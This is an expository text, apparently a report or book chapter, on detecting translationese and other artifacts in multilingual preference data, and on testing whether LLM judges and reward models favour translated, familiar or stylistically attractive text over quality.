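A hypothetical dataset has 10,000 preference pairs. In 4,000 of them, one response is translated and the other is native, and the translated response wins 2,800 times. In the other 6,000 pairs, both responses have the same origin.

A rule that uses only origin picks the translated response in every mixed pair and is right 2,800 times. It guesses in the other pairs and is right about 3,000 times. Its overall accuracy is therefore about 5,800 out of 10,000, or 58%.

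Now suppose that a reward model has only this feature and gives every translated response a bonus of b. Its total loss is

−2,800 ln σ(b) − 1,200 ln σ(−b) + 6,000 ln 2.

The last term comes from the pairs with a shared origin and doesn't depend on b. The loss is lowest when σ(b) equals 2,800/4,000, or 0.7, which gives

b = ln(2,800/1,200) ≈ 0.85.

The overall accuracy of 58% understates the link. If only 400 pairs were mixed and the translated response won 280 of them, the same rule would be right 50.8% of the time, and a developer might ignore the link. The best-fitting bonus would still be 0.85. A real reward model might learn the bonus less fully from so few pairs, but the developer should still measure the link in the mixed pairs alone, where the rule is right 70% of the time in both cases.

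This link doesn't prove that the labellers liked translated text, because translated responses may also have differed in other ways. Suppose that the translated response was longer in 3,000 of the 4,000 mixed pairs and won 2,500 of those, and that it was shorter in the other 1,000 and won 300. If ℓ is the bonus for being the longer response, then

b + ℓ = ln(2,500/500) ≈ 1.61, and b − ℓ = ln(300/700) ≈ −0.85.

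Solving these gives a bonus of about 1.23 for length and 0.38 for translation, so more than half of the original 0.85 was due to length. Logistic regression extends this calculation to several features at once, such as formatting, the model that wrote each response and readers' ratings of its accuracy.

### Predicting the label without the prompt

A developer may not think to measure the feature that matters most. A broader test is to train a classifier to predict the labels from the responses alone. If one response wins because it answers the question better, the winner should be hard to predict without the question.

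The idea of testing whether artifacts predict labels comes from research on natural language inference, in which a model predicts whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues found that classifiers given only the hypothesis were right about 67% of the time on a popular dataset, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

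Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, provide a simple version of the test. They applied it to TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs a true answer to each question with a false one. For each answer they recorded six features:

- the number of negative words
- whether the answer opened with a negative
- the rate of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average word length
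- the type-token ratio

They then trained a logistic regression, keeping both answers to each question together whenever they split the data into training and test sets. It identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. Accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negative words.

The six features predicted the labels better in HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with invented ones. The invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. The features gave an AUC of 0.973, so a randomly chosen accurate answer would score above a randomly chosen invented one 97.3% of the time.

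A classifier can predict the labels accurately without the prompt even when it isn't relying on an artifact. As Namjoo and colleagues point out, TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so a true answer often has to contain a negative. Readers can also recognise garbled or insulting text without knowing the question, and they have good reason to reject it. The developer therefore needs to find out which features the classifier used and ask native readers whether they object to those features.

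Low accuracy is reassuring only if the classifier could have detected the artifact. Six features designed for English negation and hedging would miss most translationese, so a test for translated data should add function words and the features predicted for the language pair. A stronger classifier may also detect more artifacts. Namjoo and colleagues cite a language model that reached 83% accuracy on the same version of TruthfulQA after training on the answers alone.

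A single feature can be almost useless for predicting the labels, even in a dataset that people label for quality. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that in hh-rlhf, an English preference dataset from Anthropic, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and about 72–73% of both contained refusals. Neither length nor semantic similarity separated the two groups. Several weak features might still predict the labels together, which is a reason to train a classifier as well as compare averages.

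The developer can also test a finished reward model by hiding or changing the prompt. *RRM* (Liu et al.) suggests pairing two responses with a prompt from another example. If the model still prefers the same response, that preference can't depend on how well either response answered its original prompt.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for mathematics with the questions removed from their input. In one experiment, a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question, 66.1% without it, and 64.4% with no reward model.

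Changing the numbers in a question had a large effect on the reward model's scores, so this result is weaker evidence that the model ignored the question than it looks. Xu and colleagues conclude that such models mainly check whether a solution is consistent. A worked solution usually repeats much of the problem, so the model could find many errors without the question. That is less likely for a request such as "summarise this in two sentences", where the response may give no sign of what the user asked for.

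### How a dataset's design links origin to the label

In the data from Dang and colleagues, an answer's origin strongly predicts its label. Every non-English pair compares a machine translation of Command's English answer with an answer that Command R+ generated directly in the language, and the translation lost in 91% of cases. This link is much stronger than the one in the invented example and runs in the opposite direction. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking mostly "acts as a proxy label for translated completions."

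The largest training set has 10,000 prompts in each of the 23 languages. If the 91% holds in every language except English, a rule that picks the untranslated response in those languages and guesses at random in English would be right about 89% of the time.

A Cohere reward model, rather than human annotators, chose the winning answers. It agreed with GPT-4-Turbo on an average of 87.3% of comparisons between Command and Command R+ answers across the languages. This is weaker support for the labels than it seems, because two graders that both usually prefer Command R+ will often agree, whatever their reasons. The same reward model scored the policy's responses during on-policy training, so any bias it had could affect the policy directly as well as through the labels.

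Regression can't separate the effect of translation from that of model ability here, because the translated response in the non-English pairs always came from Command. The developer would need to add a third set of responses, written by Command R+ in English and then machine-translated. Comparing these with Command R+'s direct responses would hold the model constant and vary only whether the response was translated.

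Dang and colleagues also describe an earlier project, Okapi, whose design avoids this link. Its developers translated the instructions, had the model they were training generate responses in each language, and then translated those responses into English for ChatGPT to rank. Both responses in a pair came from the same model in the same language, so origin could not predict the label. But because ChatGPT ranked only the translations, if a response was stiff in Vietnamese and the English translation smoothed it out, the label could not reflect the stiffness.

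### When the artifact lies between two texts

Translation can also change how two texts relate to each other, and a test that examines only the responses will miss this. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) found this problem in XNLI, a natural language inference benchmark in 15 languages. Professional translators had translated the English premises and hypotheses separately, so a word shared by a premise and its hypothesis could be translated as two different words.

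Inference models tend to predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words. The correct answer was entailment in 33.3% of cases. A multilingual model trained on the original English data predicted entailment 32.4% of the time in English, but an average of 27.0% of the time in the other languages, where it predicted "neither" too often.

Artetxe and colleagues then translated the English training data into Finnish and back, again treating each sentence separately. A model trained on this version predicted entailment 33.1% of the time in the other languages, and average accuracy across all 15 languages rose from 81.0% to 83.2%. When they machine-translated the test sets into English and used an English model, the same change to the training data raised accuracy from 77.7% to 82.3%. The training sets all had the same number of examples, so extra data can't explain the gains.

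Native speakers wrote a new test set in Spanish to check whether the models had become better at inference in general. Training on the back-translated data gave no clear improvement on the Spanish originals, but it helped on English translations of them. Training on translated text also made the English model less reliant on shared words, raising its accuracy from 64.9% to 80.6% on a separate test designed to mislead models with them. But it made the model worse at recognising opposites, and accuracy on a test of antonyms fell from 72.9% to 56.6%.

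A similar problem could affect preference data, though Artetxe and colleagues did not study it. Good answers often repeat key terms from the prompt. If a system translates the prompt and the response separately, it may translate the same term differently in each, whereas a model that answers the translated prompt directly can copy the term. In data like Dang and colleagues', the directly generated response might therefore share more words with the prompt, and a reward model could learn to favour that overlap.

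To check for this, the developer can calculate what share of the prompt's content words each response repeats, then compare the average share for chosen and rejected responses. If the averages differ, translating the prompt and response as one document should help. Artetxe and colleagues found smaller and less consistent effects in question-answering benchmarks whose translators had seen the related texts together.

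## Testing whether language-model judges prefer translated text

A language-model judge can favour translated text because of preferences learned in its own training, even when a dataset's labels have nothing to do with translation. Counting features in the dataset won't reveal this, so the developer has to show the judge pairs of responses that differ mainly in translationese and see which it picks.

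In a test by Zhang and colleagues, judges picked the worse text more often in languages with little training data. The researchers concluded that judges systematically favour machine-translated text over human-written text, especially in those languages, but their scores by language don't support the claim of a systematic preference.

### The back-translation test

The test uses Belebele, a reading-comprehension dataset in 122 languages. Zhang and colleagues took 200 items in each of 30 languages: ten with plenty of data (such as Finnish and Korean), ten with a moderate amount (such as Greek and Thai) and ten with little (such as Zulu and Khmer). The judge was given a request, such as to write a multiple-choice reading test in Chinese, along with two responses, the dataset's own text and the same text after back-translation by NLLB-200, a neural translation system.

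Judges often favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second, so each pair appeared in both orders. A verdict is consistent if the judge picks the same text both times. The measure, which Zhang and colleagues call bias severity, is

consistent verdicts for the machine text / all consistent verdicts.

Suppose a judge sees 200 pairs and reaches 120 consistent verdicts, 54 for the machine text and 66 for the human text. Its bias severity is 54/120, or 0.45. A judge with no preference would score about 0.5, so only a score above 0.5 means that the judge favours machine text. With 120 verdicts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so 0.45 is compatible with no preference.

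The score also leaves out the 80 pairs in which the order decided the verdict. Over all 200 pairs, the judge chose the machine text in 27% and the human text in 33%, and its verdict depended on the order in the other 40%. The 40% is the bigger problem for anyone planning to use this judge. A judge with only 20 consistent verdicts, nine of them for the machine text, would also score 0.45, so the score should always be reported with the number of consistent verdicts.

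The ideal score depends on how back-translation changed the texts. If it made them worse, a good judge should nearly always choose the human version and score close to 0. If it left only traces that native readers don't mind, a good judge should score about 0.5, and a score near 0 would indicate a bias against translated text. Zhang and colleagues treat lower scores as better throughout and designed a training method, DIBJudge, to reduce them.

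### Results by language

The first judge tested was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Its bias toward translated text was minimal in languages with plenty of data and much more severe in languages with little.

Their tables of results for individual languages cover a model from the Qwen3 family and several fine-tuned judges. These tests used Belebele and two other datasets, Aya (open-ended questions and answers) and XL-Sum (news summaries). The machine text also contained a deliberate mistake, such as the wrong answer marked as correct. The averages for the Qwen3 model before fine-tuning were:

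| Dataset | Plenty of data | Moderate | Little data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| Aya | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.272 |
| XL-Sum | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.172 |

No language scores above 0.5 on any of the three datasets, for this model or the fine-tuned ones. The highest score is 0.472, for Yoruba on Aya. The judges therefore preferred the human text in most of their consistent verdicts in every language. This contradicts the claim that judges favour machine translations, even those with errors.

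The scores do rise as the amount of data falls. A growing preference for translated text would produce this pattern, but so would a poorer grasp of the language. Imagine a judge with no preference for translation. It recognises the better text in a share k of pairs and guesses in the rest, separately for each order. Half of its guessed pairs will happen to be consistent, and half of those will favour the machine text. Its bias severity is therefore

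[(1 − k) / 4] / [k + (1 − k) / 2] = (1 − k) / [2(1 + k)].

The score is 0.09 when k is 0.69 and 0.27 when k is 0.30. These scores are close to the Aya averages for the languages with the most and the least data, respectively. A judge that could not tell better text from worse would score 0.5, so the rise could come entirely from judges identifying the better text less often.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that judges struggle in some of these languages. In its tests, seven judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions. Accuracy was highest in European languages and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the judges did little better than chance.

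The examples that Zhang and colleagues print also raise doubt about whether the "machine" text resembles ordinary machine translation. In their Aya and XL-Sum examples with a deliberate mistake, the machine text is the human text with a few words changed, so it has no visible traces of translation. If the other test items are similar, the scores measure how well judges spot mistakes. In the examples without a mistake, including the earlier one about oil, the machine text uses literary words, such as 光阴 for "time". Translation systems tend to choose common words, so these versions look more like deliberate paraphrases than ordinary machine output.

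### Whether the human texts are native

Belebele contains the same passages in every language, and Kunz and colleagues cite it as an example of a translated evaluation dataset. In languages other than English, the Belebele test therefore probably compares a human translation with a machine translation, so it can't show how judges treat native text.

Aya and XL-Sum are not built from one set of translated passages, so their reference texts are more likely to be native. Three of the languages with little data appear in all three datasets, and the Qwen3 model's scores for them were:

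| Language | Belebele | Aya | XL-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.122 | 0.376 | 0.303 |
| Kyrgyz | 0.111 | 0.174 | 0.160 |
| Pashto | 0.168 | 0.244 | 0.176 |

The judge chose the machine text more often on Aya and XL-Sum than on Belebele in all three languages, though the difference for Pashto on XL-Sum is tiny. We would expect this if judges undervalue native text, but the tasks also differ. In Belebele the judge can check a wrongly marked answer against the passage, while a false statement in an open-ended answer may be harder to notice. A better test would use one task and give the judge correct responses of three kinds: native, human-translated and machine-translated.

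### Two proposed causes

Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges confuse quality with two other properties. One is closeness to English inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. For each layer, they averaged the representations of English text to get a central point, then measured how closely the representation of a non-English text pointed in the same direction. Averaged over L layers, this gives the text's alignment score:

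LAS(x) = (1/L) × Σ cos(hₗ(x), cₗ),

where hₗ(x) is the representation of text x at layer l and cₗ is the English centre. They then subtracted the machine text's score from the human text's:

CAD = LAS(human) − LAS(machine).

A negative CAD means the machine text is closer to English than the other text. In the main analysis, the machine text won less often as CAD rose, so judges tended to choose it when it was the more English-like of the two.

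The other proposed cause is predictability. A text's surprisal, given an English translation of it, is

CSS(x) = −(1/T) × Σ log P(xₜ | English version, earlier tokens),

where T is the number of tokens. Dividing the machine text's surprisal by the human text's gives a ratio, SSR, which is below 1 when the machine text is easier to predict. For example, surprisals of 1.8 for the machine text and 2.4 for the human text give a ratio of 0.75. The model would then assign a typical token a probability of about 17% in the machine text and 9% in the human text. The ratio tended to be lower in the pairs where the judge chose the machine text.

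Both findings are correlations. Zhang and colleagues did not vary a text's closeness to English or its predictability while keeping everything else the same. An accurate, fluent back-translation may also be easier to predict, and a judge would have good reason to choose it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace the bias to particular training data, because developers disclose too little about how they train their models.

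The paper's results on closeness to English are also inconsistent. An appendix reports that conventional judges choose the machine text more often as CAD rises, which contradicts the main analysis. It also describes CAD differently, as the structural divergence between a translation and its source. Until someone resolves this, predictability is the better-supported explanation.

### Self-preference and familiar text

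Predictability may also explain self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. Zhou and colleagues cite Panickssery and colleagues, who found this tendency, and Wataoka and colleagues, who proposed that it is part of a broader preference for text with low perplexity. Almost by definition, a model assigns high probability to its own writing, but it also assigns high probability to other text made up of common words in a familiar order.

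A judge's preference for familiar text could extend to translations. Translation systems favour likely wordings, so their output may seem familiar even to a judge that did not produce it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, for example, NLLB-200 produced the back-translations, so GPT-4o was not judging its own output. If the judge also translated or wrote some of the responses, a preference for its own output could add to the effect. A developer can reduce that risk by using a judge from a different model family, although models trained on similar data may find similar text familiar.

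Zhou and colleagues tested how much familiarity explains a related bias, the preference for answers in English. They used 11,478 exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. The judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language, and was told to ignore the language. They measured the preference for English as the judge's accuracy when the right answer was in English minus its accuracy when the right answer was in the other language.

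Most judges preferred English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, the judges differed. Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always preferred English, while M-Prometheus-14B, which Pombal and colleagues trained on Claude's writing in several languages, almost always preferred the question's language.

They then compared M-Prometheus's preferences with the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Phrasing that differs from a model's usual style can raise perplexity regardless of content. To limit this effect, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite both answers in the judge's usual style and measured perplexity only on the words that carried the answer.

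The correlation was between about −0.3 and −0.4, so the judge tended to prefer the more familiar answer, but familiarity explained only 9–16% of the variation in its preferences. Adding the answer's language to the statistical model explained more of the variation. The improvement was larger for Yoruba and other languages with little data than for Chinese.

Some of the unexplained variation may be noise, since Zhou and colleagues could not check all of GPT-4.1's rewrites. They also compared answers in different languages, whereas a developer checking for translationese needs to compare translated and native answers in the same language. Familiarity could matter more in a same-language comparison, because the judge can't choose based on language. The perplexity analysis did not cover judges that reason before answering, and familiarity may matter less for them.

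### The Swedish sentence pairs

Kunz and colleagues measured familiarity directly in Swedish. Their dataset contains 600 lines of English dialogue from film and television subtitles, each with three Swedish translations. OPUS-MT, a small neural translation system, produced one, GPT-5 produced another, and a native speaker wrote an idiomatic alternative. The main annotator picked lines in which the OPUS-MT translation showed signs of translationese, so the results don't indicate how common translationese is.

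Two native Swedish speakers tagged the problems in each machine translation:

- Major errors include bad grammar, missing or wrong words, and loss of meaning.
- Minor errors are shifts in meaning and unnatural word choices, such as the formal *gåva* for a casual "gift".
- Descriptive tags mark idioms, slang, specialist language and direct translation.

A reader would therefore notice many of the problems. For example, "this dope watch" became *den här knarkklockan*, "this drug watch". GPT-5 made fewer errors than OPUS-MT in every category. Its translation was as good as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in 6%.

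The experiment tested 16 versions of open models with between 270 million and 12 billion parameters. Each model assigned a probability to every word of a translation, and its score for the translation was the average log probability per word:

MeanLP(x) = (1/|x|) × Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words),

where |x| is the sentence's length. Averaging keeps longer sentences from scoring lower just because they have more words. The models saw the Swedish sentence alone, or an instruction to translate the English line followed by the Swedish. Some versions of the instruction also included up to ten preceding lines of English dialogue.

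The table shows how often the human translation scored higher, averaged over the 16 models, with the lowest and highest model in brackets.

| What the model saw | Human over OPUS-MT | Human over GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish sentence only | 51% (46–58%) | 44% (40–47%) |
| English line and Swedish sentence | 39% (32–49%) | 31% (24–36%) |
| The same, with ten earlier English lines | 43% (35–56%) | 33% (28–37%) |

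Kunz and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards translationese. With the Swedish sentence alone, the comparison with OPUS-MT is closer to a tie, with seven models favouring the human version and nine the machine version. Most of the differences were within the margin of error of about four points. But the annotators had chosen these lines because the machine translation was flawed, so a model with a good sense of Swedish should have favoured the human version much more often.

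Showing the English line had a much larger effect. Every model then favoured OPUS-MT, by 61% to 39% on average. Adding earlier dialogue partly reversed this, probably because it made the intended meaning clearer, but even with ten earlier lines, only two models favoured the human version.

The tags help to explain the change. With Swedish alone, the best model of each of the three families scored the OPUS-MT version higher for 37–45% of directly translated lines. This rose to 54–71% when the English line and ten earlier lines were added. With Swedish alone, the models usually avoided obvious faults, favouring OPUS-MT translations with missing words only 19–32% of the time. The English text thus seems to make literal wording more likely, which fits the predictability explanation.

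The results against GPT-5 are harder to interpret because its translations were often as good as the human ones. Larger models tended to favour GPT-5's translations more when given the English line, which could reflect better judgment, greater familiarity with GPT-5's style, or both.

Training on more native text seems to help. With Swedish alone, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Scandinavian text favoured the human translation over OPUS-MT 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the original. The choice of pairs also affects the result. Kunz and colleagues repeated the test on examples from a Swedish book about translationese, and all 16 models favoured the translationese version. When they kept only pairs of equal length in which annotators agreed that the alternative was clearly better, 15 of the 16 favoured the alternative. The full set contained strong length cues in favour of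 translationese, so averaging over words does not remove every effect of length.

### Probability and judgment

These Swedish results show which sentence a model assigns a higher probability to. The model might choose a different sentence if asked which reads better, because it can assign a low probability to an unusual phrase and still rate it as good writing. The correlation of −0.3 to −0.4 in Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests that probability influences a judge's verdicts but does not fully determine them.

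A developer can test both with the same pairs by measuring the probability that the judge's underlying model assigns to each sentence, then asking the judge, in both orders, which one a native speaker would more naturally write. The developer can then check how often the judge chooses the more probable sentence. If the judge prefers the literal sentence only when its probability is higher, familiarity is a plausible cause. If it reliably chooses the idiomatic sentence even when the literal one is more probable, it may be safe to use.

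The effect of the English line also suggests that when responses answer a translated prompt, developers could show the judge the target-language prompt without the English original. Kunz and colleagues' models were translating, not judging, so developers should first check whether including the English changes the verdicts.

### Translation metrics and newer judges

Developers often use automatic metrics to choose a translation system or filter its output, and these metrics can also favour literal text. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation in 1,600 languages, compared metric scores with human judgments on a sample of translations. The two usually agreed, but the metrics tended to score literal translations higher than people did. The metrics also missed unsuitable levels of formality and scored sentences with one crucial word wrong too highly.

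*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics and a much newer judge against published human translations. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 together translated the openings of 15 recent novels from French, Polish and Japanese into English, with several rounds of review and revision. Fifteen keen readers of fiction then compared the machine and published versions, first as whole excerpts of about 8,000 words and later in passages of about 300 words.

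The readers preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 passage comparisons, or 68%. They also preferred it for 19 of 30 whole excerpts, but that result was not statistically significant. They correctly identified the machine version only 17 times out of 30, so their preference did not depend on recognising it. They marked about 101 words per thousand as poor in the machine versions and 43 in the human versions.

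All three automatic methods favoured the machine translations. Two of them, COMETKiwi and MetricX-QE, are neural models that score a translation against its source without a human reference translation. The third, LiTransProQA, uses a language model's answers to questions about literary quality, and Ferstler and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as that model.

The result for Gemini is partly circular, because the translation process used a modified version of LiTransProQA to decide which passages to revise. The machine translations had therefore already been revised to satisfy similar questions. This doesn't explain the results for the other two metrics, which the process didn't use in this way.

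The metrics may also have measured something different from what the readers judged. The readers saw only the English, so they could judge style but not accuracy. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) uses COMETKiwi to measure faithfulness to the source and measures fluency separately. If a published translator departs from the source to write better English, the translation may score lower on a faithfulness metric even though readers approve of it. Such a metric is a poor choice for selecting natural-sounding responses, even if it is good at finding mistranslations.

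Strong judges find many mistranslations. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score three other models' English translations of Buddhist texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language. The 10% with the worst scores contained 82% of the major errors in a sample of 3,000.

The same three judges also decided what counted as an error, this time with a human translation to consult, so the 82% may be too high. But of the methods Metzger tried, their scores agreed best with his own labels for 500 translations. Judges about as strong as the translating models were less useful.

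Metzger's results suggest that stronger judges will make fewer of the mistakes that raise bias severity when the machine text contains an error. They don't show which text those judges would choose if both were accurate and only one was native.

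## Testing whether reward models score style instead of quality

A reward model doesn't explain its scores, so developers have to infer what it is responding to. To test for style, researchers have checked whether scores rise when a response resembles one language model's writing, identified the preference pairs a reward model gets right only after training on them, and paired correct answers in a plain style with wrong answers in a more attractive one. Nearly all of this work is in English. Experiments with translated text have mostly measured accuracy, which is much weaker evidence of what a reward model is scoring.

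### Resemblance to one model's writing

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether reward models give higher scores to text that is typical of a particular language model. Probability alone can't measure this, because a plain, common sentence is likely under every model. They therefore compared each language model with a panel of others. For model m, prompt x and response y, they calculated the log probability per byte of text:

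s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y).

They then subtracted the panel's median:

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other models p.

Dividing a response's log probability by its length in bytes makes scores comparable across models with different tokenizers. Suppose one model gives a 500-byte response a log probability of −200, or −0.40 per byte, and the median for the other models is −0.50 per byte. Δs is then +0.10, so the response is more typical of that model than of the others.

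Finally, Fein and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between Δs and the reward. This measure compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. They used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, along with 4,800 responses, the chosen and rejected answers to 2,400 prompts from real chatbot users. Five reward models scored the responses. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including one that led a popular leaderboard at the time. The other two were a model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older model based on DeBERTa.

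| Reward model | Mean size of correlation | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.08 | +0.27 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.12 (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.11 | +0.25 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.21 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.09 | +0.24 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.12 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.12 | +0.37 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.20 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | +0.18 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.23 (Gemma-2-9B) |

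Fein and colleagues describe the individual correlations as reaching 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, but the most negative value in their detailed results is −0.23. Squaring the correlations suggests that style is associated with roughly 1% of the variation in reward rankings for a typical model and 14% in the strongest case. The correlations remained when the researchers changed the panel, the type of correlation or the length adjustment.

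One model's typical writing may score higher because it is better, but this can't explain all of the results. A capable model gives relatively high probability to correct, well-organised answers, so a good reward model should score those answers higher. Consistent with this, responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with all five reward models, and responses typical of its much smaller relative, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored lower with all five. But Gemma-3-12B is larger than both, and its correlations were all between −0.09 and 0.01.

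Disagreements between the reward models are harder to explain by response quality. Responses typical of Llama-2-7B scored lower with the Skywork Llama model (−0.21) and higher with the DeBERTa model (+0.16), so the two models can't both be measuring quality accurately. However, the DeBERTa model is weak and may just be bad at evaluating content.

The results give little evidence that a reward model also favours the writing of the language model it was built from. For the two Skywork models built on Qwen3, the correlations with their own base models were 0.06 and −0.05.

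Pooling all 4,800 responses is also a problem because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. The difference between the scores of a poem and an answer to a tax question has no clear meaning. A stricter test would check whether the response in each pair that is more typical of a model also gets the higher reward, controlling for independent accuracy ratings. For translated data, a version of the Translationese-index that doesn't need the source text could replace Δs.

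### Preferences that a reward model has to memorize

Counterfactual memorization measures how much a reward model's success on a pair depends on having trained on that pair. Verhoeven and colleagues define it as

CM = E[P(chosen ≻ rejected) | pair in the training data] − E[P(chosen ≻ rejected) | pair not in the training data],

where E is an average over reward models trained on different subsets of the data. Suppose the models that trained on a pair give its label a probability of 0.95 on average, and those that did not give it 0.40. CM is then 0.55. The models could only learn this label by memorizing it, because everything else they learned pointed the other way. If the two averages are 0.95 and 0.93, the pair follows a pattern that the models also learned from other pairs.

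Verhoeven and colleagues estimated both averages by training the same model on 25 subsets of each dataset, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of five. They kept all of a user's pairs together so that a reward model could not learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to another. They then labelled the responses with 84 features, such as length, politeness and agreement with the user, and trained a small neural network to predict CM from these features and information about the users and the models.

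One of the datasets was PRISM, in which about 1,400 people rated responses from 21 language models. Verhoeven and colleagues call the identity of the model that wrote each response the strongest determinant in PRISM. The reward models were not given the models' names, so they must have detected each model's habits from the text. In their discussion, however, Verhoeven and colleagues rank another feature higher, which is how much better the user rated the chosen response. Some of that feature's effect may come from the training objective for PRISM, which included the size of the rating difference.

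The reward models tended to score responses from some language models higher, even in pairs they had not seen. When one of these responses was labeled as the worse one in a pair, accuracy fell moderately if the pair had been in the training data and substantially if it had not. The reward models had learned a general rule based on which model wrote the response and then memorized exceptions to it.

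Like Fein and colleagues' correlations, the rule is partly sound, because people also tended to prefer the language models that the reward models favoured. It causes errors when a usually good model writes a bad answer.

In the second dataset, Community Alignment, one Llama model wrote every response, so the writer's identity could not help predict memorization. Information about the users was among the best predictors, mainly because of participants with no more than a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these participants and the others in their English or their topics, and suspect that the reward models were picking up on how the data was collected.

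The reward models were small, with one billion parameters, and reached only 63% accuracy on unseen PRISM pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues trained them for three passes through the data to study memorization, although accuracy had peaked after one. A reward model trained in the usual way would probably memorize less. The team repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a three-billion-parameter model, and the results correlated strongly with those from the smaller models. They draw no conclusions about models above ten billion parameters.

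The method could be useful for translated data, but an average CM would be misleading. In the data from Dang and colleagues, translated responses lost 91% of the time. A reward model that had learned only to prefer the untranslated response would be right about most unseen pairs, so those pairs would have a low CM and show no sign of a problem. The 9% in which the translated response won would have a high CM. It would therefore be better to compare the two groups than to average them.

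### Style against correctness

RM-Bench tests reward models on the same correct and incorrect answers written in several styles, from short and plain to long with Markdown formatting. In its hard setting, the correct answer is in a plainer style than the incorrect one. A reward model that scored only correctness would do as well here as when the styles match.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five reward models. It also introduces a second test, Arena-StyleConflict, built from human votes on chatbot answers, using pairs in which style conflicts with the human preference. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

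| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard setting | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 60.0% | 22.9% |
| InternLM2 7B | 58.3% | 50.7% |
| GRM, Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| GRM, Llama 3.2 3B | 48.9% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 44.6% | 20.3% |
| Mean | 52.5% | 32.8% |

The reward models could average 52.5% because they can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, or because they can but give too much credit for formatting. To find out which, a developer needs the score on the same answers with matched styles. If that score is 75%, style accounts for the drop to 52.5%. If it is also about 52.5%, the reward model can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones even when their styles match.

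Scores far below 50% are easier to interpret. On Arena-StyleConflict, the Mistral model disagreed with the human preference in about four of five pairs, so its disagreement was systematic. The test is deliberately unrepresentative because it contains the cases in which people's usual style preference did not decide the vote. Individual votes are also noisy, so even an excellent reward model would not reach 100%.

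All five models are small and most date from 2024. The strongest current reward models may do considerably better.

Fein and colleagues ran a simpler test that changed only the opening of an answer. They took questions with known answers and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some of the options. When the correct answer had this opening, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer stated with doubt.

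A user might reasonably prefer a correct answer without the hedge, but would have no good reason to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Because the researchers controlled the wording, this result is much stronger evidence than a correlation. It also shows that a single phrase can outweigh correctness, so a stiff or literal phrase could plausibly do the same.

### A translated benchmark

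The experiments so far used mainly English text. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models in 23 other languages by translating RewardBench, a standard English benchmark, with Google Translate. Removing items that translated badly or made sense only in English left about 2,870 pairs per language, covering chat, safety and reasoning.

Every model did worse on average in other languages than in English. Language-model judges lost about 3%, while dedicated reward models and models trained with DPO lost more than 8%. In ordinary chat, one reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B lost 20.8 percentage points, while GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.6. The judges included much larger models, so these results don't show that reward models are inherently worse than judges at other languages.

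Scores were 1–3% higher with Google Translate than with NLLB, a weaker translation system. Poor translation may have damaged the better response in some pairs, or produced language that was hard for the models to process. Neither explanation involves a preference for or against translated text.

Gureja and colleagues also checked whether the English labels were still right after translation. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with the labels in 80–87% of a sample before the researchers filtered and refined the data, and in 94–98% afterwards. In most disagreements, the annotator had chosen a helpful but harmful response over a refusal. The researchers discussed these cases with the annotators before settling the labels, so the later figures are not fully independent. Even so, wrong labels probably explain only a small part of the gap between English and the other languages.

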